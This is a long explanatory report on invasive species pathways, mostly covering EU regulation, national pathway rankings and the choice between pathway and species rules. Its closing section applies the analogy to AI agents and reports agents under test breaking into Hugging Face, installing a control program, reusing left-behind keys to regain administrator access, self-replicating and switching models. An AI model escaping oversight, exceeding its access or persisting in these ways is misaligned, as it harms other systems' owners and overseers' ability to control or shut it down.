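Escaped plants were more likely to establish than contaminants or stowaways, probably because gardeners had looked after the escaped plants. Once established, all three groups became invasive at similar rates, between 26% and 30%.

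The study doesn't measure damage directly, but it records how many types of seminatural habitat each species occupies. Invasive plants that arrived as contaminants occupied about 1.5 times as many habitat types as other invasive plants. If damage were proportional to this number, contaminants would score about 35 (23 × 1.5) and escapes 46, but the two would score about the same per species introduced. The number of habitats is only a rough guide to damage, because a plant can grow in many places without doing much harm in any.

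The study covers only plants found growing outside cultivation, so the chance that a newly imported garden plant will become invasive is much lower than 7.7%. Many released plants also count as escapes. Only release differs clearly from what chance would produce, with 19 invasive species where about seven would be expected if the pathway made no difference. The differences between the other three pathways are much less certain.

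### Belgium's ranking

Article 13 of EU Regulation 1143/2014 requires each member state to analyse how species of Union concern are unintentionally introduced and spread. The state must then identify the pathways that need priority action because of either the "volume of species" or the damage those species could do.

*Pathways of unintentional introduction and spread of IAS of Union concern* (Gosse, Reniers and colleagues, 2018) was Belgium's first full ranking. It covered the 49 species then on the EU list. It left out release because release is intentional, but included dumped pets and garden waste, which count as escapes.

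Each species received an impact score of up to 12, based on its dispersal, its colonisation of natural habitats, and its effects on native species and ecosystems. Experts then rated how often each species used each pathway as low (0.33), medium (0.66) or high (1). To score a pathway, each species' impact score is divided by ten and multiplied by this frequency, and the results are added together. For example, two species can arrive as food contaminants, the Asian hornet (impact score 12) and the weed *Parthenium hysterophorus* (6). If both rarely use the pathway, the pathway's score is 0.33 × (1.2 + 0.6), or 0.59, which matches the published figure.

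The published formula also multiplies by the species' chance of establishing in Belgium, on a scale from 1 to 5. The food score can be reproduced only by leaving this factor out, so the analysts apparently counted establishment only within the impact score, where it was meant to adjust the rating for dispersal. Species that are unlikely to survive in Belgium may therefore count for more than they would under the published formula.

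These were the seven highest-ranked pathways:

| Pathway | Species | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural dispersal (unaided) | 40 | 35.44 |
| Pets, aquarium and terrarium species (escape) | 31 | 23.97 |
| Ornamental plants (escape) | 18 | 16.62 |
| Angling and fishing equipment (stowaway) | 16 | 12.50 |
| Botanic gardens, zoos and aquaria (escape) | 19 | 12.31 |
| Transported soil, vegetation and similar material (contaminant) | 18 | 10.69 |
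| Hitchhikers on boats (stowaway) | 11 | 10.35 |

Natural dispersal comes first partly because the analysis covered spread as well as introduction. Ranking by number of species gave a similar order because weighting by impact changes little. The EU lists species for the harm they do, so most of them have high impact scores. The frequency ratings have more effect on the ranking. They put ornamental plants well ahead of botanic gardens and zoos, even though slightly fewer species use the ornamental plant pathway.

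The analysts recorded their confidence in each frequency rating but did not include it in the score. If the international literature mentioned a pathway that nobody could confirm for Belgium, they entered 0.33 instead of zero. For example, the water plant *Cabomba caroliniana* can spread on boats, but in Belgium it grows in isolated ponds where nobody goes boating. The analysts avoided overlooking possible routes this way, but three doubtful entries count for about as much as one well-documented main route.

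The choice of species had the largest effect on the marine pathways. Canals and ships' hulls scored zero and ballast water only 1.20, because the EU list contained no marine species. Gosse and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores do not mean that marine pathways are unimportant. They suggest analysing a larger set of species, perhaps all alien species.

### Germany's broader list

For Germany, Rabitsch, Heger and colleagues (2018) used more species and a simpler score. Their *Analysis and prioritisation of pathways of unintentional introduction and spread* ranked 37 pathways by the number of species using each, counting both the EU's listed species and others that Germany's nature conservation agency classes as invasive.

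The broader list makes the German ranking less dependent on which species the EU regulates. But a simple count gives the same weight to a species' main route and a route it has used once. This method would rank zoos and botanic gardens above ornamental plants in the Belgian data.

A country that uses only the EU list has to update its ranking whenever the list grows. Jacobs and Reniers (2023) repeated the Belgian exercise for the longer list in *Pathways of unintentional introduction and spread of 88 invasive alien species*. The EU added another 26 species in 2025, according to the Joint Research Centre's *A benchmark for monitoring the continued impact of Regulation (EU) 1143/2014*. Belgium's latest edition, *Summary table on Pathways of unintentional introduction and spread* (National Scientific Secretariat on Invasive Alien Species, 2026), covers 114 species and still ranks pathways both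 by number of species and by impact and frequency.

### Will future invasions use the same routes?

A pathway's past frequency is a weak guide to its future risk, because people change what they move and how they move it. Bird introductions rose rapidly after 1860, when enthusiasts founded societies to bring in foreign species. In the Czech Republic, plant releases levelled off in the early twentieth century, perhaps because people had already tried most of the suitable species. Melting sea ice is now opening Arctic routes along which ships could carry cold-water species between the Atlantic and the Pacific.

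Records also depend on research effort. Czech records of plants that arrived as contaminants rose sharply in the 1960s and 1970s. Pyšek and colleagues think this was most likely because a new research department had begun studying plants in man-made habitats.

One alternative is to ask experts which species are likely to arrive next. In Roy, Bacher and colleagues (2018), *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, experts considered 329 species and selected 66 that were not yet established in the European Union but could threaten its biodiversity within ten years. Stowaway routes made up 24% of the expected pathways for these species, compared with 8.1% of the known pathways of alien species already established in Europe. Escape was still the most common, but its share was about 36%, compared with 60% for the established species.

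Part of this shift may come from how the experts compiled the list. They worked in five groups, one of which dealt only with marine species, and each group had to produce its own shortlist. Marine species therefore had a better chance of selection than they would in a database full of land plants, and they account for 13 of the 24 species expected to arrive as stowaways. The exercise also excluded fungi, microorganisms and pests already covered by plant-health law, many of which travel as contaminants. It also compared a small group of threatening species with all established ones, including harmless ones. A growing role for stowaways is plausible, but the threefold increase is not a reliable forecast. Among the 66 species, no single pathway stood out as the main route for the most dangerous ones.

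The experts scored species using a simplified version of the expected-harm formula. They rated arrival, establishment, spread and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the ratings, for a maximum of 625. The product does not estimate expected harm, because a species rated 5 for arrival may be far more than five times as likely to arrive as one rated 1. Roy and colleagues used the scores only to guide discussion. Two plants with the maximum score ended up in the "high" category, while the black striped mussel, which scored 216, ended up in "very high".

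Expert forecasts can still be useful. After a similar exercise for Great Britain in 2013, seven of the ten top-ranked species were first recorded there within two years of the list's publication, including the top-ranked quagga mussel in October 2014. The list may have led people to look for these species, but it clearly included several that were about to arrive or had arrived unnoticed. The European Union has since repeated its own exercise. Nunes, Venter and colleagues (2025), in *Invasive Alien Species Horizon Scanning in support of implementation of Regulation 1143/2014*, prioritised 165 species and considered 57 of them the greatest threats to biodiversity.

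### Risk and the cost of control

A government with a fixed budget also needs to know how much harm it can prevent, and at what cost. Suppose one pathway causes 100 units of expected harm a year, and spending €1 million on it would prevent 2% of that harm. Another causes 30 units, but the same money would prevent half. The money would prevent 2 units of harm on the first pathway and 15 on the second. A moderate risk with a cheap control may therefore deserve more money than a high risk with no workable control.

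Gosse and colleagues rank pathways by impact and leave the question of which ones can be managed for a separate, later step. Natural dispersal ranked first, but none of the three action plans that Belgium then chose to develop covers it. That is reasonable, because there is nobody to regulate when a species spreads unaided.

In the Czech figures, releases account for fewer invasive species than escapes, but each release carries a higher risk. Each release also has an identifiable applicant, so a permit system could prevent a good deal of harm without requiring inspections of thousands of gardens.

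The hardest figure to find is how much harm a control would prevent. Essl and colleagues explain that researchers often have no data from before a rule took effect, that governments phase rules in, and that growing trade can hide any improvement. In one of the clearer cases, new introductions through fish and shellfish farming in Europe declined after controls were tightened, while introductions by the other main marine pathways increased.

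### Global priorities and missing data

The CBD's 2014 note suggests priorities for countries that lack information of their own:

- **Escape:** All countries should give high priority to keeping alien species confined, particularly in horticulture.
- **Contaminants:** Countries with large imports should give priority to plant- and animal-health measures, especially for farm and forestry products and for live bait and food.
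- **Stowaways:** Countries that receive many ships and vehicles may need to give priority to managing them, particularly around ports.

These suggestions are a sensible starting point, but they rest mainly on counts of past introductions. Ranking pathways by economic cost would have produced different suggestions, since contaminants and stowaways have cost far more than escapes. The suggestions omit deliberate release, although the note identifies it as one of the three most frequent pathways. A country with an important canal would also have to add corridors.

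Better national rankings would require data that most countries don't have. At least 95% of the databases that Essl and colleagues surveyed had no information on how pathways had changed over time. Many also didn't show which pathway mattered most for a species that had used several. Coverage was uneven, with 78 databases covering all or part of North America and 75 covering Europe, compared with ten for Asia and seven for Africa. Researchers had also done little to link pathways with impacts, and they had not done large-scale tests of methods for comparing the damage done by species as different as a fish and a fungus.

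Border inspections could supply some of the missing figures, but inspectors usually choose what to search and often don't record the consignments they find clean. Without those records, 50 infested consignments could be 50 out of 100 inspected or 50 out of 10,000. Essl and colleagues recommend following a US programme that samples consignments at random and records the clean ones too. Another option is a short blitz, in which officers search everything on one route. In one week in May 1990, officers in Los Angeles searched all the baggage of 16,997 passengers on 153 flights from high-risk countries and found substantial illegal imports of fruit, vegetables and animal products.

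## What have the European Union's pathway action plans achieved?

Every EU member state now reports having an action plan for its main invasion pathways, but the official reports don't establish that the plans have reduced arrivals. Article 13 of EU Regulation 1143/2014 required the plans by July 2019, but by February 2022 only 12 of the 27 states had adopted one and sent it to the European Commission.

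### What Article 13 requires

The duties apply to the invasive alien species of Union concern, which are named on the Union list. *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2019) gives each state 18 months from the list's adoption to analyse how these species unintentionally arrive and spread in its territory and marine waters, and to identify its priority pathways. Within three years of the list's adoption, each state must "establish and implement" one or more action plans for those pathways.

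An action plan must contain a timetable and describe the measures, including voluntary codes where appropriate. The measures should be based on an analysis of costs and benefits. In particular, they should raise awareness, keep listed species out of goods, vehicles and equipment, and add border checks to the existing official controls. The public must have an early chance to comment. States must send their plans to the Commission and review them at least every six years. A plan can comply fully with Article 13 without a budget, a named body for each measure or a target for reducing arrivals.

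The Commission adopted the first list, of 37 species, in July 2016. The deadlines in Article 13 run from the list's adoption and, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021), from each update as well. The list had grown to 66 species by 2019 and 88 by 2022, and the EU added another 26 in 2025. Under the Commission's interpretation, plans covering those 26 are due in 2028.

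Listing is also slow. A risk assessment takes at least two years, and the listing decision takes at least one more. A new invader's pathway could therefore go without a plan for six years after experts begin to assess the species. The ban on importing and selling the species normally applies sooner, once the listing takes effect.

### Listed species only

Because Article 13 covers only species on the Union list, a busy pathway can rank low if mainly unlisted species use it. Varga and Rausch (2024), in *Assessment of Action Plans for Priority Pathways of Invasive Alien Species*, compared the plans of six countries in Central and Eastern Europe, and Romania's is an example. Stowaway and contaminant were the main categories among all 506 alien species identified in Romania, together accounting for 63% of them, but escape was the most common among species of Union concern. Romania gave priority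 to pathways from both groups, but a state doing only what the law requires would have concentrated on escapes.

Cost also affects which species the EU lists. In 2021 the American mink was still not on the list, although it seriously harms native wildlife and thousands of European fur farms bred it. Several governments had opposed listing it because each farm would then have needed an authorisation. None of the six plans makes fur farms a priority pathway.

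Similarly, only one of the 66 species listed in 2021, the striped eel catfish, was marine. Governments worried that marine species spread too easily to monitor and control at a reasonable cost, especially those that enter the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal. A Mediterranean state could therefore have complied with Article 13 while hardly considering the canal. The regulation also excludes organisms that cause animal diseases, as well as many plant pests, because other EU laws cover them. This removes many contaminants from the analysis.

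### Are pets and garden plants covered?

Article 13 applies only to unintentional introduction and spread. If escape counts as intentional because people import pets and garden plants on purpose, the plans need not cover escapes.

The regulation does not define "unintentional", but Article 7 gives some guidance. It restricts trade in listed species, bans their intentional release and requires states to prevent unintentional introductions, including those caused by gross negligence. A turtle that gets out of a badly fenced pond therefore fits the unintentional class fairly well. An owner who drops an unwanted turtle into a lake has released it intentionally and broken Article 7, even though the Convention on Biological Diversity's scheme classifies this as an escape.

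Most states have included both cases. According to Varga and Rausch, the Commission's 2021 review found that 13 states had prioritised escapes of pets and aquarium species, and 11 had prioritised escapes from horticulture. Belgium's ranking covered dumped pets and garden waste. Croatia wrote one plan for contaminants and stowaways and another for natural spread, but left out escape. Its government may have considered escapes intentional, or it may have relied on other laws to deal with them.

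Some states went beyond the legal minimum by analysing intentional pathways. One such pathway scored highly in Slovakia's analysis, and Pergl and colleagues report that many EU countries have asked for such analyses.

Including escapes makes sense because a sales ban does not remove the animals people already own. Under Article 31, people who owned a pet before its species was listed may keep it until it dies, provided that it cannot escape or breed. A turtle may live for decades after the listing. The pond slider, a turtle once popular as a pet, now lives in the wild in 26 member states.

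The table compares the six plans that Varga and Rausch examined. "Listed species" is the number of species on the Union list that each country used. "Financial planning" means that the plan includes some financial planning, not that the government has provided the money.

| Country | Listed species | Priority pathways | Pets and ornamental plants | Natural spread | Financial planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
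| Croatia | 49 | 17 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slovenia | 88 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Austria | 66 | 17 | Yes | No | No |
| Slovakia | 66 | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hungary | 66 | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Romania | 88 | 11 | Yes | No | Yes |

Differences in method explain some of the variation. Slovenia weighted species by how widespread they already were, giving zero weight to those not yet in the country. Slovakia concentrated on 45 species that had small populations or were likely to arrive soon, which better suits a plan meant to prevent introductions.

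Under Article 13, states must also coordinate their plans regionally where they can. All six countries share the Danube basin, but only Austria and Slovakia made connected waterways a priority pathway. Romania's plan lists the Danube as a priority area but does not list waterways as a priority pathway. An aquatic species moving down the river would therefore pass through countries with different priorities.

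### What Austria's plan contains

Austria considered 66 listed species, 28 of which occur in the country. It combined 17 subcategories of the standard scheme into 12 priority groups and left ranking them to the next revision. Ornamental planting is associated with 47 species, more than any other pathway, compared with 33 for soil and other habitat material, 30 for botanic gardens and zoos, 29 for pets, and 28 for machinery.

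For each group, the plan sets out measures on public information, research and links with other pathways. The measures for pets include marking listed animals individually so that authorities can identify them. People who may legally keep such an animal until it dies can have it marked voluntarily. Another measure is a request that shops take back unwanted animals, which gives owners an alternative to releasing them. Measures for other pathways cover botanic gardens and zoos, construction work, and road and rail infrastructure.

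The plan identifies the main stakeholders and states whether each measure is mandatory or voluntary, and whether it is continuous or has an end date. Experts rated the cost and benefit of each measure as low, medium or high, because they had no established method for calculating either. The plan recommends promptly carrying out measures with low cost and high benefit. Of the six plans, only Austria's explicitly uses a cost-benefit analysis to choose measures, although Article 13 calls for one.

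Austria's plan has no financial planning. It indicates whether a take-back scheme should be cheap or expensive, but not where the money will come from. The indicator for each measure tracks only whether the measure has been carried out. A take-back scheme could score well because many shops had joined, even if just as many turtles were still ending up in ponds.

Other plans have different weaknesses. Hungary names the responsible parties for each measure, but gives few specific dates because most of its measures are continuous. Romania sets targets and outcome indicators for 41 measures, but does not tie them to particular pathways. One of these measures is to write detailed plans for the priority pathways, which Article 13 had already required. Croatia plans protocols for detecting and managing listed species that have not yet arrived but are likely to come in as contaminants. It allows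 four years to prepare half of them and another four for the rest.

Britain kept Article 13 after leaving the EU. The amended British text of *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires the responsible authorities to analyse pathways jointly and replaces the Union list with a list of species of special concern. Britain can therefore change which species its analysis covers without waiting for the EU.

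### Late plans and court cases

In June 2021, the Commission sent 18 states letters of formal notice, the first step in an infringement case. The states listed in European Boating Industry's *Biodiversity* include Belgium, Germany, Greece and Italy. A year earlier, Pergl and colleagues had cited published pathway rankings for all four countries. In these countries, at least, the delay came after the analysis, when governments had to agree on measures.

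Lack of money may have been part of the problem. Agence Europe's *European Commission says EU makes progress in tackling invasive alien species*, on the Commission's 2021 review, reported that some states lacked the funds or administrative capacity to deal with invasive species. The Commission proposed no changes to the law in that review because the regulation had been fully in force only since July 2019.

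Germany, Spain and Croatia then dropped out of the proceedings. The European Commission sent the other 15 states reasoned opinions, the last formal warning before court, according to its *Protecting biodiversity* (2022). In January 2023 the Commission decided to take Bulgaria, Ireland, Greece, Italy, Latvia and Portugal to the Court of Justice, as Agence Europe's *Six Member States referred to Court of Justice for failure to act* reported. The Commission brought the action against Italy that March. A later case against Ireland, described in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 15 March 2024* (2024), concerns missing penalties for people who break the regulation, not pathway plans.

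The Court of Justice found in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 14 November 2024* (2024) that Bulgaria had failed to establish and implement a pathway action plan and send it to the Commission, and that it had no adequate surveillance system for listed species. The Court ordered Bulgaria to pay the legal costs but did not fine it. Under the EU treaties, a fine in such a case normally requires a second action, if the state still does not comply.

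By 2026 the European Environment Agency could report that all member states had identified pathways and put plans in place. Its briefing, *Recent progress in managing invasive alien species in the EU*, is based on government reports for 2019 to 2024. The court cases may have encouraged the late states to finish, although some might have done so anyway.

When Varga and Rausch compared the six plans in December 2024, only Slovenia's and Romania's took account of all 88 species then listed. Under the Commission's interpretation of the deadlines, the other four countries had until July 2025 to cover the species added in 2022.

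### Have governments carried out the measures?

The EU's reporting rules make it hard to establish what the action plans have achieved. Under Article 24, member states must report how effective their eradication and management measures have been, but for pathways they only have to submit the action plans. They report the cost of complying with the regulation "when available".

The European Environment Agency's figures reflect this difference. States took more than 300 rapid eradication actions, of which 188 succeeded at least partly or temporarily and 15% had no effect. For pathways, the agency reports which ones governments have prioritised, but not how many boats have been cleaned or how many shops take back turtles. Escape is the most common category among the prioritised pathways. Among the transport pathways, governments most often direct measures at soil and other habitat material,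 hitchhikers on boats, and fishing equipment.

More information is available about containment permits, which are separate from the action plans and allow research institutes, zoos and others to hold listed species. Nineteen states had issued these permits, but authorities had not inspected every holder, and in some cases the number of specimens did not match the number authorised. If inspectors can't keep up with a known list of permit holders, they will probably find it harder to check thousands of garden ponds and boats.

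### Have fewer species arrived?

First arrivals in the EU are a poor test of the plans, because 68 of the 87 species covered by the latest reports had already reached it before 2019, leaving few for the plans to keep out. Arrivals in individual states would be more informative, but natural dispersal from a neighbouring state was a reported pathway for more than 30% of the species. Measures such as cleaning fishing equipment do not stop species like the Asian hornet from spreading this way.

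Raccoons and Egyptian geese have kept spreading outwards from central Europe, but both were established before the plans existed and can move without human help. Their continued spread does not prove that the plans have failed, because the plans could have prevented other introductions in the meantime.

The timing also makes it hard to compare the periods before and after the plans. The latest reports cover 2019 to 2024, and 15 states still had no completed plan in early 2022. States had to set up surveillance systems by January 2018, and these could increase recorded arrivals even if actual arrivals were falling.

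The EU's ban on selling listed invasive species has applied to the first of them since August 2016, so a fall in the number of pond sliders escaping from gardens might be due to the ban and not to an action plan. Comparing listed with unlisted species could help separate the two effects. For example, a rule that makes anglers clean their nets should reduce the spread of both listed and unlisted water plants, but the ban directly affects only the listed ones.

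A researcher could compare the 12 states that had plans by February 2022 with the 15 that did not, counting new arrivals on each pathway before and after the plans. The states would have to classify pathways the same way, which they don't yet do. For example, Hungary made horticulture a priority, while the other countries in Varga and Rausch's comparison recorded similar plants under ornamental use. States that finished their plans early may also have better-funded agencies that find more species, so the researcher would need to know how much effort each state had put into looking for them.

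## Should regulators target pathways or species?

Rules that target species suit organisms that people trade on purpose, because the importer knows the species or can find out. For organisms that travel unseen, rules that target pathways are more suitable. Some trades need both, since a potted plant may become invasive and may also carry unidentified insects.

A species rule bans people from importing, keeping or selling a named organism, such as the signal crayfish in the European Union. A pathway rule sets out how people must carry out an activity, whatever organisms are involved. Ships must treat their ballast water, for example, and exporters must heat or fumigate wooden pallets. The EU's action plans combine the two, because member states must manage pathways, but only for species on the Union list.

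A government can ban listed species, or it can require approval for every new one, which keeps out unstudied plants until they have been assessed. *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management* (Lodge, Simonin and colleagues, 2016) describes an intermediate option in the United States, where the Department of Agriculture can bar a plant that looks risky until the department completes a full assessment.

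### The case for pathway rules

Species lists work badly for hidden organisms because there are too many candidates. Leung, Springborn and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Pathway-level risk analysis* that about 6,800 species of wood borer could reach the United States in wood packaging. Only 58 borers established there between 1909 and 2008. Assessing thousands of species to find the few that matter would take years, whereas heat treatment doesn't require identifying the larvae in the wood.

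Regulators can't reliably tell from border records which species will arrive. Of the 21 bark and longhorned beetles that became established in the United States over that century, three never appeared in the interception records that Leung and colleagues used. Some of the other 18 may have become established before inspectors first caught them, because the records begin in 1950.

Regulators can also try to keep out all stowaways and contaminants because, as Lodge and colleagues point out, nobody expects any benefit from these organisms. Pallets are treated before the goods leave, and a border officer can check for the official mark without having to identify a larva. Pyšek and colleagues add that general measures, such as cleaning machinery and hulls, may stop species other than the intended target.

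In *Trade, transport and trouble* (2009), Hulme noted that richer economies tend to have more alien species, often because they import more goods, and that the link with imports is especially clear on islands. Since 1950, faster and cheaper transport has made goods harder to trace and pests harder to intercept. Hulme therefore saw the assessment of whole pathways as the front line of prevention. Analysts can predict where invasions are most likely by combining maps of climate, habitat and points of entry with models of how many organisms arrive and how they disperse. Inspectors can use these predictions to focus on a port before anyone knows which species will arrive there.

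The main practical drawback is that international pathway rules can take decades to agree. Work on the ballast water convention began in 1992, according to Essl and colleagues, and the convention took effect 25 years later. The EU's process for listing a species is also slow, but much faster.

### The case for species rules

Harm varies widely within a pathway. Most garden plants never escape, so a ban on importing ornamental plants would end a large harmless trade to stop a small dangerous one. A species rule imposes costs only on trade in the dangerous species, while a pathway rule imposes them on everyone who uses the pathway, including exporters whose pallets were never infested.

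However, charging everyone is not necessarily unfair. *How to manage biological invasions under globalization* (Perrings, Dehnen-Schmutz and colleagues) describes the cost of invasions as an unintended side effect of trade, for which the people responsible are seldom legally liable. If nobody can tell which pallet will bring in an invasive beetle, a small charge on every pallet may be the closest a government can get to making the polluter pay.

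Trade law also favours precise rules. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on health measures requires governments to base import restrictions on science and risk assessment and to disrupt trade as little as possible. An importing country can meet these conditions more easily with evidence about one organism than with a general concern about a pathway. Lodge and colleagues think better risk assessment has allowed countries to adopt stricter environmental rules since the 1990s and early 2000s, when many people thought the agreement discouraged such rules altogether. Pathway rules that follow an international standard, such as the wood packaging rules, have legal protection, so trade law mainly hinders countries that want to go beyond the standard.

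Rules that target species depend on predicting which species will cause harm. Some screening systems score a species on 15 to 50 questions and reject it if the total passes a threshold. Others use statistics to find the traits that past invaders shared, and may need only one to seven of them. Lodge and colleagues report accuracies of 75% to 92% for these methods.

Even a very simple test can be useful. Reuben Keller applied one to 154 alien fish that people had introduced to fresh waters in the continental United States, using only climate match and whether the fish had already established elsewhere. The test would have flagged 74% of the fish that later had major impacts, but only 16% of those that never established. However, tests that rely on past invasions are weakest for species that have never had the chance to invade.

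Because most species are harmless, even an accurate test rejects many of them by mistake. Suppose dealers want to import 1,000 new plant species, of which 20 would become invasive, and the test classifies 90% of each group correctly. It rejects 18 of the 20 invaders and 98 of the 980 harmless species, or 116 species in total. If every species is worth the same to the trade, screening is worthwhile only if an average invader does more than about 6.4 times as much damage as a species earns (116 ÷ 18).

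Lodge and colleagues think screening easily meets this kind of condition, because the damage from an invasive species is usually much larger than what one more species adds to the trade, and because customers who can't buy a rejected plant will mostly buy another. The second reason is convincing for garden shrubs, but less so for a new crop or timber tree with no close substitute.

### When is each cheaper?

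Whether a pathway rule or a species ban is cheaper depends largely on how likely the regulator is to identify the dangerous species in time. Suppose that a country receives a million consignments a year on one pathway, and that these figures apply:

- The pathway carries 100 minor pests. Each has a 1% chance of establishing this year and would do €3 million of damage in total, so their combined expected damage is €3 million (100 × 0.01 × €3 million).
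- It also carries one major pest, with the same 1% chance of establishing but €300 million of damage. Its expected damage is also €3 million.
- Treating every consignment costs €2 each, or €2 million, and halves each pest's chance of establishing.
- A ban list costs €0.5 million in assessments, enforcement and lost trade. It stops the major pest completely if the pest is on the list, and has no effect on the others.

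Treatment prevents €3 million of expected damage, for a net gain of €1 million. The list prevents €3*q* million, where *q* is the chance that the regulator has foreseen the major pest, for a net gain of €(3*q* − 0.5) million. If the country does both, the net gain is €(0.5 + 1.5*q*) million, which is less than the sum of the separate gains because each measure leaves less damage for the other to prevent.

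| Chance of foreseeing the major pest | Treatment only | Ban list only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €1.0 million | €0.1 million | €0.8 million |
| 50% | €1.0 million | €1.0 million | €1.25 million |
| 90% | €1.0 million | €2.2 million | €1.85 million |

With these invented numbers, treatment alone is best if *q* is below one third, the list alone is best if *q* is above two thirds, and doing both is best in between. Other assumptions would change these limits. If the same risk were spread over two million consignments, treatment would cost €4 million and lose money. If there were 300 minor pests, treatment would gain €4 million, more than the list could gain even with perfect foresight.

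For traded plants and fish, *q* can be fairly high because somebody can assess each species before it goes on sale. An approval system raises *q* further because it keeps out unfamiliar species by default. For insects in packaging, *q* is probably low.

### What have cost-benefit studies found?

The best evidence for species rules comes from plants. The University of Notre Dame's *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* describes an analysis in which Australia's plant screening, which is nearly 90% accurate, produced a net economic benefit even with deliberately low estimates of damage and high estimates of the plant trade's value. Springborn, Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States*, also estimated substantial net benefits from screening plants in international trade.

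Leung and colleagues calculated whether one pathway rule, the wood packaging standard, was worth its cost to the United States. Treatment costs about $1.50 per pallet, and introducing the standard cost the economy an estimated $437 million. The standard reduced infestations by only 52%. An average new borer does $34 million of damage a year, after an assumed delay of ten years. The study still estimated a net benefit of $11.9 billion by 2050, because the rule would keep out 105 species that would each have caused damage year after year. Total benefits would not exceed total costs until 2024.

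The result depends heavily on the main model's assumption that the number of arriving insects rises in proportion to imports. In an alternative model, arrivals grow at a fixed rate regardless of trade, and the rule prevents only 22 establishments and loses money. The main model's assumption has some support, since *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens* cites earlier research that closely links trade with the arrival of new species within a region. But even in the main model, the rule made a net gain in only 53% of simulations once Leung and colleagues included every source of uncertainty. They compare the rule to insurance, which often costs more than it pays out but protects against a disaster. They counted only losses to timber producers and homeowners, so any ecological damage the rule prevents would be an additional benefit.

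Each of these studies compares one approach with doing nothing, and they cover different trades, so they don't show which approach would work better for the same trade. Hulme noted in 2009 that most pathway models predicted where species would establish, and that few tested inspection strategies or compared control measures. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* that researchers and governments still rarely compare policies with what would have happened without them, though their article is mainly about controlling species after arrival.

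Enforcement also affects the comparison. *The impacts of biological invasions* (2025) attributes the weak performance of many institutions that manage alien species to inconsistent criteria, politics and poor enforcement. A list that looks cheap may achieve little if nobody checks the shops, and a treatment rule has the same problem if exporters stamp pallets they haven't heated.

### Which rule fits which pathway?

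In *Invasion pathways at a crossroad*, Hulme examined one difficult case for each of the six pathways. The table lists each case and the rule that seems to fit it best.

| Pathway | Difficult case | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Moving a threatened species to a new place to save it | Species: approval of each proposal |
| Escape | Pets and aquarium animals | Species: screening before sale |
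| Contaminant | Parasites and diseases of wildlife | Pathway: health rules for traded animals |
| Stowaway | Organisms on tourists' clothing and equipment | Pathway: cleaning and inspection |
| Corridor | Navigation canals | Pathway: canal design and barriers |
| Unaided | Spread across national borders | Neither: monitoring and rapid response |

Release and escape suit species rules because somebody has chosen the organism. Screening pets before sale is particularly important because, as Lodge and colleagues note, some owners will almost certainly release any widely sold species or let it escape. But a list of banned species doesn't stop people from dumping animals that are still legal, so shops that take back unwanted pets are useful whatever the species. Moving threatened species is difficult because, although the applicant can name the species, it may never have lived outside its native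 range, so there is no record of how it behaves elsewhere. Hulme called for new methods of assessing such species.

A species rule is sometimes the only practical way to regulate hidden contaminants. The US ban on salamanders lists the hosts of the fungus it targets, because an inspector can recognise a salamander but may not be able to see the infection. The ban was possible only because scientists already knew about the fungus. Hulme also wanted better ways to predict which native species a new disease would harm.

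The EU once banned maples from China to keep out one beetle. The ban was a pathway rule, since it covered one commodity from one country, but it was based on a species assessment. According to Essl and colleagues, some countries assess every new combination of commodity and origin, while others still assess pests one at a time and only occasionally consider commodities. Knowledge of particular species can also make stowaway rules cheaper to enforce. Lodge and colleagues suggest concentrating on ships from regions where high-risk species live.

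A canal has no importer to screen or consignment to refuse, so the main decisions are whether to build it and whether to include a barrier. Those decisions still require information about species. Hulme wanted methods for predicting which species would become invasive once a canal connected two regions.

For unaided spread, a government can use a list of species in neighbouring countries to decide what to look for, but it also has to decide where to look. Aichi Target 9 covered species and pathways, but not sites. Some places deserve attention because many organisms arrive there, and others because an invasion would do exceptional damage. Barrow Island, off north-western Australia, qualifies for both reasons, because an industrial development brought in people and goods and the native wildlife is unusually intact. Experts there combined information on species, pathways and sites, and prioritised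 searching for alien invertebrates around the workers' camp, the airstrip and the barge landing.

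## Do the six categories fit the ways AI agents could end up uncontrolled?

Escape fits AI agents fairly well, and AI companies reported several cases of it in 2026. The other categories fit less well, mostly because messages, passwords and pieces of code moved between computer systems, but whole agents did not. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) wrote its scheme for living organisms, so applying it to AI is only an analogy and has no official standing.

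### What corresponds to the organism?

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. An AI agent is a model running with tools, such as a web browser, that let it act over many steps with little human direction. The companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models private and let customers use the models over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

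An agent is uncontrolled if it runs or acts where no responsible person can reliably direct it or shut it down. A United Nations scientific panel described loss of control similarly in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

The weights are the nearest thing to a seed. They do nothing in storage, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can start an agent from them. A running copy is more like an adult animal. Agents also leave behind things such as code and stolen passwords, which other agents can use later.

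The classification depends on which of these counts as the organism. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. If the weights are the organism, nothing escaped, because OpenAI's account of the intrusion lists stolen credentials, data and code but no copied weights. If the running agent is the organism, it escaped only in part. It acted on other people's systems while the model presumably kept running on OpenAI's computers. If code counts, some of it left, because the agents installed a control program on Hugging Face's servers.

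Material that agents leave behind can be used by other agents after the first ones have stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the company's internal storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

An agent is also not tied to one set of weights. The essay *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and a freely available program that sends requests to a model. Such an agent can spread by copying the files, without moving any weights. In the discussion of the essay, its author expects early versions to depend on a commercial model that they don't control, so the company that runs the model could presumably cut them off. Agents may even change models. Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that Irregular, a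 testing company, observed this.

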